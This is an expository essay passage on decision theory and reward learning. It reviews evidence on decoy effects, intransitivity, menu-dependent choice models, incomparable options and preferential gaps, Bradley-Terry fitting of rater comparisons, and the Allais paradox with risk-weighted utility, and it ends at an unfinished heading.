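In most experiments on the attraction effect, participants read tables of numbers, whereas shoppers more often look at a television's picture or taste a drink. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) tested whether this difference changes the effect.

| How participants learned about the options | Comparisons | Significant attraction effects |
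|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers with pictures or descriptions | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute experienced, pictured or described without numbers | 27 | 0 |

In one study, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33. The decoy was a 28% chance of $30, which is clearly worse than the $33 gamble. When people read the chances as numbers, adding the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When they saw the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it. Some decoys may even have made the similar but better option less popular. When a watery grape drink was added to a choice between normal grape and cherry, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

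The discoverers of the effect replied that a decoy works only if people notice that the target is better, and that the decoy should not be repulsive in itself, like a rotten apple among other fruit. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, adds that Frederick and his colleagues made the options look more realistic but did not make people pay for what they chose. These replies explain only some of the failures. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) reports that Trendl and colleagues met the defenders' conditions in 2021, using real films, and found an effect of almost exactly zero.

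That article proposes that the attraction effect also requires people to see more easily that the target beats the decoy than that the competitor does. In the test, people judged the size of shapes. A small rectangle meant as a decoy may look smaller than both the target and the competitor, and then it favours neither. The effect appeared with star-like shapes, where people found it much easier to see that the target beat the decoy than that the competitor did. It did not appear with rectangles in the same triangular layout. The condition is plausible, but it narrows the effect's reach, since few pairs of real products come with a third that is plainly worse than one and not the other.

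The attraction effect doesn't seem to require numerical descriptions. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people apartments described by numbers or by graphs. They found a robust effect overall, but its strength depended on this format and on the order of the options.

Lang reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects from leading marketing journals and found that most still lacked realism, mainly because participants did not pay for their choices. In the studies that compared real with imaginary purchases, real payment strengthened the attraction effect and mostly weakened the compromise effect. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found no compromise effect in a preregistered test, either in people or in the AI models built to imitate them.

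The largest test outside the laboratory used 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, inferred which wines were available to each shopper from other customers' purchases in the same shop on the same day. They looked at pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better rated on a wine app. When one wine of the pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines in the shop, shoppers chose it more often, a shift of roughly 1%. Wines were not randomly assigned to shops, so differences between shops could explain some of the shift.

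The attraction effect therefore seems real but fragile, and it is much smaller in this shop data than in the original experiment. It probably poses the greatest risk to reward learning when people choose from lists of prices and ratings, as on a flight-booking site. The risk is probably lower when a rater compares two chatbot answers, because there is no third option or table of attributes.

### Preferences that go round in circles

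Tversky looked for a different inconsistency in 1969, using choices between only two options at a time. His five gambles had prizes that fell from $5 to $4 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Cards showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to choose between neighbours by the prize, but between the first and last gambles by the chance of winning. From 18 students, he selected eight who had leaned this way in a preliminary session, and had each of them make every choice 20 times. Most of the eight roughly followed the pattern he expected, usually choosing the first gamble over the second, the second over the third and so on, but the last over the first.

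Tversky had picked students who were likely to show the pattern, so his result is weak evidence of how common it is. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober later objected more fundamentally that a person's usual choices can form a cycle even if her preferences never do. Suppose a woman's ranking of A, B and C varies with her mood. A third of the time she ranks them A, B, C; a third of the time B, C, A; and a third of the time C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive, but she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

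A better test uses the fact that a transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If her ranking is transitive at every moment, then:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The moody woman scores exactly 2 and passes, while someone who follows the cycle 90% of the time on each pair scores 2.7 and fails. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) reports that Regenwetter and his co-authors found little evidence against transitivity when they reanalysed published data with suitable statistical methods. This fits Loomes and Pogrebna's gambling experiments, in which reversals almost disappeared when all the answers came from choices. Li and Loomes, however, found more intransitivity in choices about delayed payments.

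Passing the test doesn't make a person's choices suitable for a single reward function. The Bradley-Terry model that best fits the moody woman gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair, where she in fact splits two to one. Her preferences are transitive at each moment, but no one ranking describes her over time. (Some newer training methods tolerate cycles instead of forcing choices into a single score.)

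### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that a reasonable person's choice between two options may depend on what else is on offer. A polite guest declines the last apple in a bowl, but if there is a second apple, she takes the one she would otherwise have declined. This breaks the rule that an option good enough to choose from a larger set is also good enough to choose from a smaller set that contains it. But she has made no mistake, because taking the last apple would be rude.

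In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He would have learned something about his host from the extra option. Huber and colleagues mention a diner who never orders the most expensive main course. If the restaurant adds a more expensive one, he becomes willing to order the dish he had ruled out. They distinguish such cases from their own experiments because the diner has a rule about the menu itself, whereas their students needed no such rule to be swayed by a decoy.

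Defenders of the standard theory reply that Sen has described the options too coarsely. Taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another are different outcomes, so the guest can consistently rank the first below taking nothing and the second above it.

This reply is convincing about apples, but the same reasoning could explain away any apparent inconsistency. A student who switches beers because of a decoy could be choosing "the $1.80 beer with a worse one beside it", which is a different outcome from "the $1.80 beer". If every menu creates new outcomes, no outcome appears on two menus, and no pattern of choices across menus, including that of Huber's students, can be inconsistent under the theory.

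The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The rudeness of taking the last apple is a good reason to distinguish it from taking one of several, but the presence of a worse beer presumably isn't a good reason to prefer one beer to another. With this limit, the theory again rules out some patterns of choice, but someone must judge which reasons are good before testing whether choices are consistent, and the choices can't settle that. A designer of reward functions has to make the same judgement. To represent the guest's manners, a reward function must include how many apples are left as well as whether she has one, and the designer has to know that this matters.

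### Scores that depend on the menu

Choice modellers have their own version of redescription, in which an option's score depends on the whole set on offer. The most general form, the universal logit model, keeps the Boltzmann formula but gives option *j* a separate score for every set S that contains it. Like unlimited redescription, it rules out no pattern of choice probabilities, because the modeller can set each score to the logarithm of the required probability.

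Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, make such a model easier to restrict and interpret by splitting each score into parts:

score of *j* in S = base score + effects of single other options + effects of pairs of other options + …

The context effects then correspond to particular terms. A decoy adds to the target's score. A similar option, such as the blue bus, subtracts from the red bus's score. The compromise effect is a positive term for a pair of options, because the middle camera gains from having an extreme on each side. The number of possible terms grows quickly, reaching more than 500,000 per option when there are 20 options, so Zhang and his colleagues use a neural network whose design limits how many other options can interact at once.

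They compared its predictions with those of a fixed-score model and a model that includes only the effects of single other options. Their measure was log-likelihood, which can be converted into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model gave to the option people actually chose. On data held back from training, the results were:

| Choices | Fixed scores | Effects of single options | DeepHalo |
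|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 46.1% | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| Travel to shops, San Francisco area | 17.8% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Travel to work, San Francisco area | 38.7% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

Most of the improvement in fit to the travel data comes from the effects of single options. For shopping trips, the effects of three or more options together added almost nothing to the fit, so a model can leave them out and still describe the data well. Leaving them out also makes the model testable again, because some patterns of choice would contradict it.

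Better predictions don't show that anyone's preferences depend on the menu, because the data combine many travellers' choices. The extra terms may partly reflect the bus problem, in which everyone has a fixed ranking. In a survey of London journeys, where the models could also use features such as cost and travel time, the typical probability rose from 42.1% with simple fixed scores to 50.5% with a neural network that ignored context, and to 52.6% with DeepHalo. Most of that gain came from using the features more flexibly.

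A model with context terms also makes it harder to say how much a person values an item. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with invented market shares for soft drinks, in which Pepsi beats Coke by 98% to 2% but each splits the market evenly with 7-Up. No fixed scores fit these figures, because Pepsi and Coke would both need the same score as 7-Up. Context terms can fit them in several ways. One way is to give all three drinks the same base score and have Pepsi's presence lower Coke's score by 3.89 (the natural logarithm of 98/2). Another is to give Pepsi a base score 3.89 higher than the others and have 7-Up's presence remove that advantage. Both versions predict the same choices for every pair, and suitable terms for larger sets would make them agree there too, but people value Pepsi and Coke equally in the first version and value Pepsi far more in the second.

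Zhang and his colleagues acknowledge that choices cannot identify the separate terms. Choices do determine how a set of other options changes the gap between two items. Yet they interpret Pepsi's lead over Coke when no other drink is present as an inherent preference that holds regardless of context. By their formula, that lead is the logarithm of the odds when the two drinks are offered alone. Being offered as a pair is also a context, and the lead includes whatever effect each drink has on the other.

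A developer who needs one score for Pepsi has to adopt a convention, such as using only choices between Pepsi and Coke or averaging over the menus customers usually see. The first would put Pepsi far ahead of Coke, while comparing each with 7-Up would put them level. More data on the same choices would not show which of these scores is the value people place on Pepsi.

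## Are some options impossible to rank?

Another objection to completeness is that for some pairs of options, a person has no ranking at all. The standard example comes from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, one of his students had to choose between joining the Free French Forces in England and staying at home with his mother, who had already lost one son. The student had strong reasons for each and could not see that either was better. If he neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them, he has a preferential gap.

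### No unit, no ranking or no knowledge

Philosophers often call such options incommensurable, but Chang (2013) writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that they have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The student's trouble might be that no unit measures both options, that the options have no ranking, or that they have a ranking he doesn't know.

A missing unit is the least serious of these. Chang points out in *Hard Choices* that no unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement each contribute to a good life, yet the achievement clearly contributes more. The student could likewise rank saving his mother's life above an afternoon of handing out leaflets. Chang still thinks that missing units make expected utility theory at best an inaccurate picture of the value of options. That is a fair objection to reading utilities as amounts of value,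 but it does not apply to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which needs no unit in advance and builds a scale from how a person ranks gambles.

Ignorance adds to the student's difficulty, since he can't be sure that he will reach the front or that his mother will cope. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. It probably would, but he might still not know how much each of those consequences matters.

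Completeness fails only if no ranking exists between two options. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, accordingly define two options as incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

### The small-improvement argument

The main argument that some options are impossible to rank starts with a slight improvement to one of them. Suppose the Free French offer the student a posting where he would be a little more useful.

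1. Neither joining nor staying is better than the other.
2. Joining with the new posting is better than joining without it.
3. Joining with the new posting is not better than staying.
4. If joining and staying were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. By step 2, joining with the new posting would then be better than staying, which contradicts step 3.
5. So joining and staying are not equally good, and by step 1 neither is better.

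The improvement has to be in the same respect in which the options are being compared. A $50 gift would make joining more lucrative, but if the question is what the student ought to do, the money may not make joining any better.

In 1986, Joseph Raz applied the argument to a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. A version about preferences is older. Andersson and Hsieh find a hint of it in work by Leonard Savage from 1954 and a full statement from 1958 by Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa.

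Critics of the argument mostly attack the third step. When the student considers the new posting, he may fail to see that joining is now better than staying, but that doesn't mean he sees that it isn't better. The version about preferences is harder to reject, because it requires only that he not prefer the improved option. He might lack that preference even if one option is better, because he cannot tell which.

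### Why neither option seems better

If the ranking exists but is unknown, the standard theory of value needs no change. Joining might be slightly worse than staying, and the new posting might not make up the difference, but the student couldn't tell. Chang replies with a case in which the chooser seems to have all the information. Someone is choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie by which tastes better to her right now, and she finds neither tastier. She adds whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it, and still finds neither tastier. Chang concludes that the chooser isn't missing any facts, because she is the authority on how things taste to her.

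The argument is persuasive but not decisive. Comparing pie with pie is easier than comparing pie with sorbet, so she may be sure that cream improves the pie but unsure whether it improves it enough to make it better than the sorbet. But anyone who defends hidden rankings this way has to believe that some exact amount of cream would be enough, even if the person eating cannot discover what it is.

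John Broome holds that the ranking is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that joining is better than staying. This explanation adds few assumptions, since everyone already accepts that words like "better" have borderline cases. It also undercuts the small-improvement argument. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument cannot distinguish options that have no ranking from options whose ranking is indeterminate.

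Broome went further and argued that vagueness rules out incommensurable options. Suppose the Free French keep improving their offer until joining is clearly better than staying. Some offers along the way should be borderline, meaning it is unclear whether joining is better yet. Broome relies on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that staying is better than joining, but not false that joining is better than staying, then joining is better. If the original options were incommensurable, it would be false that staying is better than joining, and it would remain false as the offer improved. By the principle, joining would then be clearly better for every supposedly borderline offer, so none would really be borderline. A single tiny improvement would have to make joining better, which Broome finds incredible.

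The argument depends on the principle, and Andersson and Hsieh report that critics have published many counterexamples to it. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, also doubts Broome's argument and offers a formal model in which vague comparisons and incommensurable options coexist.

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang objects that people can settle a vague case by decree. Once a barber declares that a borderline customer counts as bald, no important question remains. If the student declared that joining counts as "better", he would still wonder what to do. A defender of vagueness can reply that this difference comes from the stakes. "Dead" is a vague word too, and doctors who stipulated a meaning for it would still worry about when to remove a patient's organs.

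Raz accepts the small-improvement argument and concludes that the options are incomparable, so only negative comparisons between them are true, such as that neither is better. He also argues that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of being a companion, which is why most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their husband or wife for a month. He doesn't think their indignation shows that companionship is worth more than any sum, since people who take the money are not acting against reason. Chang answers that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Chang's objection may be less damaging than it sounds, because a model of one person's preferences has to describe her as she is, including the conventions she takes part in.

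The harder question for Raz is how anyone can choose rationally between incomparable options. He answers that she has good reason to take either, and her wants can settle the matter. If a pear and a banana are incomparable and she wants the pear, taking it is rational. Chang objects that if her wanting the pear is relevant, it should have counted in the original comparison and made the pear better. If it isn't relevant, appealing to it changes the question. But her objection has force only if a rational choice needs a positive verdict about how the options compare. Amartya Sen argued that it is enough to choose something that is no worse than the alternatives, and on that rule the student may do either. (Whether a series of such choices could leave him worse off is a separate issue.)

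Chang herself thinks the options are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. To show that they are comparable, she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one plainly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart. Chang claims that a small difference in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so the next sculptor up is also comparable with Mozart, and so on up to Michelangelo.

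This argument resembles an old paradox. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something that isn't a heap, but removing grains one at a time eventually does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's step from one sculptor to the next may be plausible for the same bad reason, and that no argument of this type is likely to establish parity. The objection seems right. Parity might still exist, but the case for it would have to rest on Chang's description of it. She says that the sorbet and the pie differ in tastiness by some amount, unlike two identical bowls of sorbet, but that the difference favours neither.

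If two options are on a par, choosing one may not reveal an existing preference for it. Chang thinks that when the reasons for each option don't settle the choice, a person can commit herself to one and thereby give herself a new reason to pursue it. If the student commits himself to his mother, an observer who infers that he had always ranked staying above joining would be mistaken. Rabinowicz analyses parity differently: one option is better when people are rationally required to prefer it, and two are on a par when people may rationally prefer either. A student with a firm preference for joining would then satisfy completeness, even though joining is not better than staying.

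The dispute between these views of value is unresolved, but researchers can model preferences without settling it. On all of these views, the student may have no preference to report when he is asked.

### Utility without completeness

The economist Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in 1962. The axiom was inaccurate as a description of people, he wrote, and "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Later economists, including Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok in 2004, extended and clarified his approach. In the form given by Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, a set *U* of utility functions represents the person's preferences, and she finds one gamble at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees:

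p is at least as good as q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U

If some functions in *U* rank *p* higher and others rank *q* higher, she has a preferential gap between them. If *U* contains only one function, or several that all rank gambles in the same order, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

Suppose two utility functions represent the student's values, one giving more weight to his country and the other to his mother. A small improvement to an option adds one point to its score under both functions.

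| Option | Country function | Mother function |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 3 | 0 |
| Join, with the new posting | 4 | 1 |
| Stay | 0 | 3 |
| Stay, with a little more money for his mother | 1 | 4 |

Both functions rank joining with the new posting above joining without it. They rank joining and staying in opposite orders, even after the new posting raises joining by one point. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, which no single function can reproduce. The representation also gives the improvement needed for the student to prefer joining, which is more than three points under the mother function.

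The same rule gives a definite answer to some gambles over options he can't rank. In a puzzle like one Caspar Hare described, the student chooses between two plans that let a coin decide his future. Under the first, he joins with the new posting on heads and stays with the extra money on tails, so he gets a small improvement either way. Under the second, he stays on heads and joins on tails, with no improvement. The first plan averages 2.5 under both functions and the second averages 1.5, so he should prefer the first. Yet however the coin lands, he will not prefer what he gets to what the other plan would have given him. Hare thinks he should take the improvement. Someone who thinks he should compare the plans only by what he gets on heads and what he gets on tails will disagree, and will have to give up either the agreement rule or part of the way it handles gambles.

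The same mathematics applies under several interpretations of the functions in the set. They could be competing views within the student, different ways of making "better" precise (Broome), the preferences that reason permits (Rabinowicz), or, for someone who believes in a hidden ranking, guesses about what it is.

A gap in a person's ranking can also come from their beliefs. In a model by Truman Bewley, a person has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and ranks one option above another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. Nielsen and Rigotti give the example of someone who can't choose between insurance policies. She may be unsure how likely she is to fall ill or how much risk she is willing to take. Information about illness would help only with the first uncertainty.

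### Looking for missing preferences

Forced choices don't show whether people are indifferent between two options or unable to rank them. Adding a "no preference" option is not enough, because people may choose it for either reason. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, found a way to separate the two. Participants chose between two urns of 100 red and black balls and won €15 if the experimenters drew their colour. Participants knew the mix in one urn, which changed over 21 decisions from all red to all black, five balls at a time. The mix in the other urn stayed the same, and participants didn't know it. In each decision, they could also let a fair random device pick the urn.

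Someone who thinks the unknown urn gives her a 40% chance is indifferent when the known urn also offers 40%. If the known urn offers 35% or 45%, she should have a preference, so she should use the random device at most once. Someone whose estimates range from 33% to 47% has no preference at 35%, 40% or 45%, and may use it three times.

| Options | People analysed | Used the random device at least twice |
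|---|---|---|
| Known urn or unknown urn, both paying €15 | 35 | 48% |
| Known urn paying €15 or a certain €7.50 | 40 | 10% |
| Known urn paying €15 or unknown urn paying €20 | 38 | About 60% |

The drop to 10% makes carelessness an unlikely explanation, since careless people should have used the device just as often when one option was certain. Raising the prize on the unknown urn also led people to use the device at higher known chances, as predicted. If the person with estimates of 33% to 47% cares only about average winnings, a €20 prize makes the unknown urn worth the same as a known chance of between 44% and 63% of winning €15. The samples are small, however, partly because Cettolin and Riedl left out everyone who had chosen a plainly worse option at either end of the list, though they report similar results with those people included.

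A person with complete preferences might also use the device repeatedly because she likes what it offers. She could rank a random draw between the urns above either urn, for instance because it softens the effect of the unknown odds. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), adds a task to test this. Of the participants who used the device repeatedly, about half behaved as if they had gaps in their preferences, about a third as if they liked to randomise, and the rest in a way that fits either explanation. Only half of all participants used the device repeatedly, so the clear evidence of gaps comes from roughly a quarter of the full sample.

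In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva cite these experiments as evidence that a taste for randomising is widespread. The two explanations may overlap, since some people may toss a coin because they have no preference. *Difficult Decisions* describes a mechanism that limits how much behaviour even very general models of complete preferences can explain. Choices that did not fit standard expected utility usually fell outside those limits too, and people who made them were more likely to randomise on purpose.

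Nielsen and Rigotti asked more directly. In an online study, they showed 639 people pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. People could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or say that they didn't know how they ranked them. To encourage honesty, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers, ignoring any question they had answered with "don't know", and later choose a gamble for them.

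39% of people said "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. They seem to have understood the difference between not knowing which option they preferred and being indifferent. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people to compare a gamble with itself, 93% called the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People tended to call gambles equal when the payments were similar and to say "don't know" when the payments were far apart, as one would expect if gaps in preferences come from large trade-offs.

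Uncertainty about the probabilities explains little of this. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told a new group the exact probability, 37% still reported one. So in these gambles, people mostly had difficulty weighing risk against reward.

The share of people with gaps in their preferences depends heavily on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti list earlier experiments in which it ranged from about 10% to 87%. When they hid some payment amounts and gave others as awkward formulas, 76% of a new group said "don't know" at least once. This shows that people will give that answer when they need it, but some of them presumably just couldn't work out what was on offer.

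The same 639 people also answered every question without the "same" and "don't know" options. They contradicted 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when those options were available, and nearly everyone did so at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps people are unaware of, which would bring the share of people with gaps to 98%. In support, they found that more people reversed on the questions where more people said "don't know", with correlations of 0.80 and 0.83. But ordinary noise would produce the same correlation, because people make more mistakes on hard questions, so the 39% is better evidence than the 98%.

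Forcing people to choose also made them less consistent. Cycles appeared in 4.0% of forced choices and in 1.7% of the strict preferences people stated freely (3.3% if statements of indifference count too). Nielsen and Rigotti attribute a significant portion of the forced cycles to indifference and gaps in people's preferences, since 29% of them involved a pair that the person had elsewhere called equal or unrankable. But 22% of the choices without cycles also involved such a pair, so the extra contribution is modest.

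All these experiments involve small sums of money, which are among the easiest things to compare. If some people can't rank two gambles worth about $10, people probably have trouble ranking a career against a family more often, though none of these experiments measured that.

### Forced choices between unrankable options

Raters who compare two answers for a reward model often have to pick one. Suppose Sartre's student had asked a chatbot for advice, and raters compare three replies. Reply A recommends joining and reply B recommends staying. Reply A+ is reply A with a clumsy sentence rewritten. Raters split evenly between A and B, and also between A+ and B, but 95% prefer A+ to A.

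In the Bradley-Terry model, two options that split choices evenly have equal scores. A and A+ each split evenly with B, so all three must have the same score. But odds of 95 to 5 for A+ over A require A+ to score higher by the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.9, so no set of scores can fit all three comparisons.

A fitting procedure will still produce scores. If the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A.

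| Comparison | Raters | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

The model understates the raters' one clear preference and predicts two preferences they don't have. Its errors also depend on how the developer chose the pairs. If raters compared A+ with A ten times as often as each other pair, the model would predict that 78% of them choose A+ over B. A chatbot that always gave the highest-scoring reply would recommend staying if its options were A and B, but joining if they were A+ and B, even though A+ differs from A only in the rewritten clumsy sentence.

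These figures would not prove that any rater has a preferential gap. Half of the raters might firmly believe that the student should join and half that he should stay, while all of them prefer better prose when the advice is the same. Each rater would then have a complete ranking, and the conflict would come from pooling the rankings. Or every rater might rank all three replies close together but make fewer mistakes when comparing two that are nearly identical.

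Asking each rater the same questions several times would expose the disagreement, because the two camps would each answer consistently. It would not separate gaps from mistakes, since a rater who can't rank A and B and a rater who often errs could both switch between them. Letting raters say "don't know" as well as "equally good" would help identify gaps, as it did with Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles. A single "tie" button would not, because raters could press it for either reason. A developer who has recorded only a tie can slightly improve one of the replies and ask again. An indifferent rater should now prefer the improved reply, while one with a gap may still have no preference.

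## Is it irrational to violate the expected-utility axioms?

Defenders of preference models can reply that reversals, decoys and gaps are evidence of people's mistakes, and don't count against the expected-utility axioms, just as errors in adding up a bill don't count against arithmetic. On this view, a good model of a person's values should correct the mistakes. The reply works only if the axioms are standards of rational choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) argues that they are, taking the axioms one at a time, and is one of the fullest defences of that view.

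### Four gambles

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised four gambles that test independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option preserves their order. Gustafsson gives the prizes in dollars. If a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize, they look like this:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
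| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because a certain million is too good to risk. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because an 11% chance of winning is hardly better than a 10% chance. No utility function allows both preferences. If u(5) is the utility of $5 million, and so on, the preference for gamble 1 requires:

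u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0), or 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

The preference for gamble 4 requires the opposite:

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), or 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1)

In the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in gamble 1 as in gamble 2, and the same in gamble 3 as in gamble 4, so by the independence axiom they should not affect either choice. Without that column, the choice between gambles 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between gambles 3 and 4.

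In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a milder version, with imaginary prizes close to a month's income. When one option was certain, 82% took it. When neither was certain, 83% took the larger but less likely prize, and 61% made both of these choices. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022) and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and imaginary and the middle prize is close to the top one. It tends to reverse when the risky gambles split their probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes.

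A related pattern is the common-ratio effect. Someone might prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, even though both chances have only been divided by four. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, found that how often this happens also depends on the design of the experiment, so although people do violate independence, no single percentage describes how often.

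Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory to describe such choices. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and a loss matters more to them than an equal gain. They also replace probabilities with decision weights. In the 1992 version, the weight on a chance *p* of the best prize is:

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

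Raising a chance from 99% to 100% adds about 0.09 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only about 0.009. Giving up certainty therefore feels costly in gamble 2, and the missing percentage point in gamble 4 hardly registers. (Estimates of the curve differ widely between studies.)

An accurate description of people's choices doesn't settle whether those choices are mistaken. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory, first made both of Allais's choices himself. He then laid the gambles out by ticket, as above, and decided that his preference for gamble 4 had been an error. But when Paul Slovic and Tversky showed students the arguments on both sides in 1974, most of those who had violated independence stood by their choices. So we can't generally assume that a model that corrects Allais's choices gives people what they would want on reflection.

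### Is it rational to care about the spread?

Expected utility theory already allows for some caution, since someone who values a fifth million less than the first will turn down many gambles with a high average prize. The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* that a rational person may also care about the gamble as a whole, including how bad its worst outcome is and how much its outcomes vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory.

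Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the utility of the worst outcome. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of the chance of getting at least that much. For a gamble with two outcomes:

value = u(worst) + r(chance of the better outcome) × (u(better) − u(worst))

If r(p) = p, the person maximizes ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious, because a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%. Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, winning $1 million has utility 1 and winning $5 million has utility 2.

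| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

The cautious person makes both of Allais's choices. Buchak defends her by arguing that utilities measure how much she wants each prize and probabilities measure how likely it is, but neither determines how much of a safe minimum she should give up for a chance of something better. Averages might determine this for someone who plays thousands of times, but someone who plays once won't receive the average. Buchak also accepts stochastic dominance, as Gustafsson acknowledges, so the cautious person still prefers a gamble that offers better chances of better outcomes.

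The main reply is that such a person can lose money needlessly when she makes choices in sequence. Suppose she already holds the certain million. A trader says he will draw a ticket and, if it is one of the first 11, offer to swap her million for a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If he makes the offer, tickets 12 to 100 will have been ruled out, and the swap will be worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, to her. She foresees that she would accept it, so waiting for the draw amounts to holding gamble 2, which she likes less than the million. She therefore pays the trader a small fee to go away, although she could have kept the whole million by waiting and refusing the swap. Gustafsson uses a scheme of this form to argue against violating independence.

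She would avoid the fee if she could decide now to refuse the swap and then stick to her decision. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls its psychological feasibility a fundamental problem, since she has to refuse the swap at the moment she wants it. Gustafsson thinks refusing would also be irrational, because once the ticket is drawn, only the outcomes that are still possible should guide her, and among those she prefers the swap.

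In 1989 the economist Mark Machina challenged the premise that people should ignore what can no longer happen. He described a mother who has one treat and two children. She is indifferent between the children, but would rather toss a coin for the treat than simply give it to either child. After the coin favours Abigail, she prefers to give Abigail the treat. Machina concluded that a possibility that didn't come about can still matter. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat". That seems right about the mother. But the premise is close to the independence axiom, under which people should ignore tickets that pay the same either way, so someone who doubts the axiom has a similar reason to doubt the premise. The scheme does show that Buchak's cautious chooser will sometimes pay to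 limit her own later choices, which is a drawback of her attitude but not obviously a proof that it is irrational.

### A money pump for a cycle

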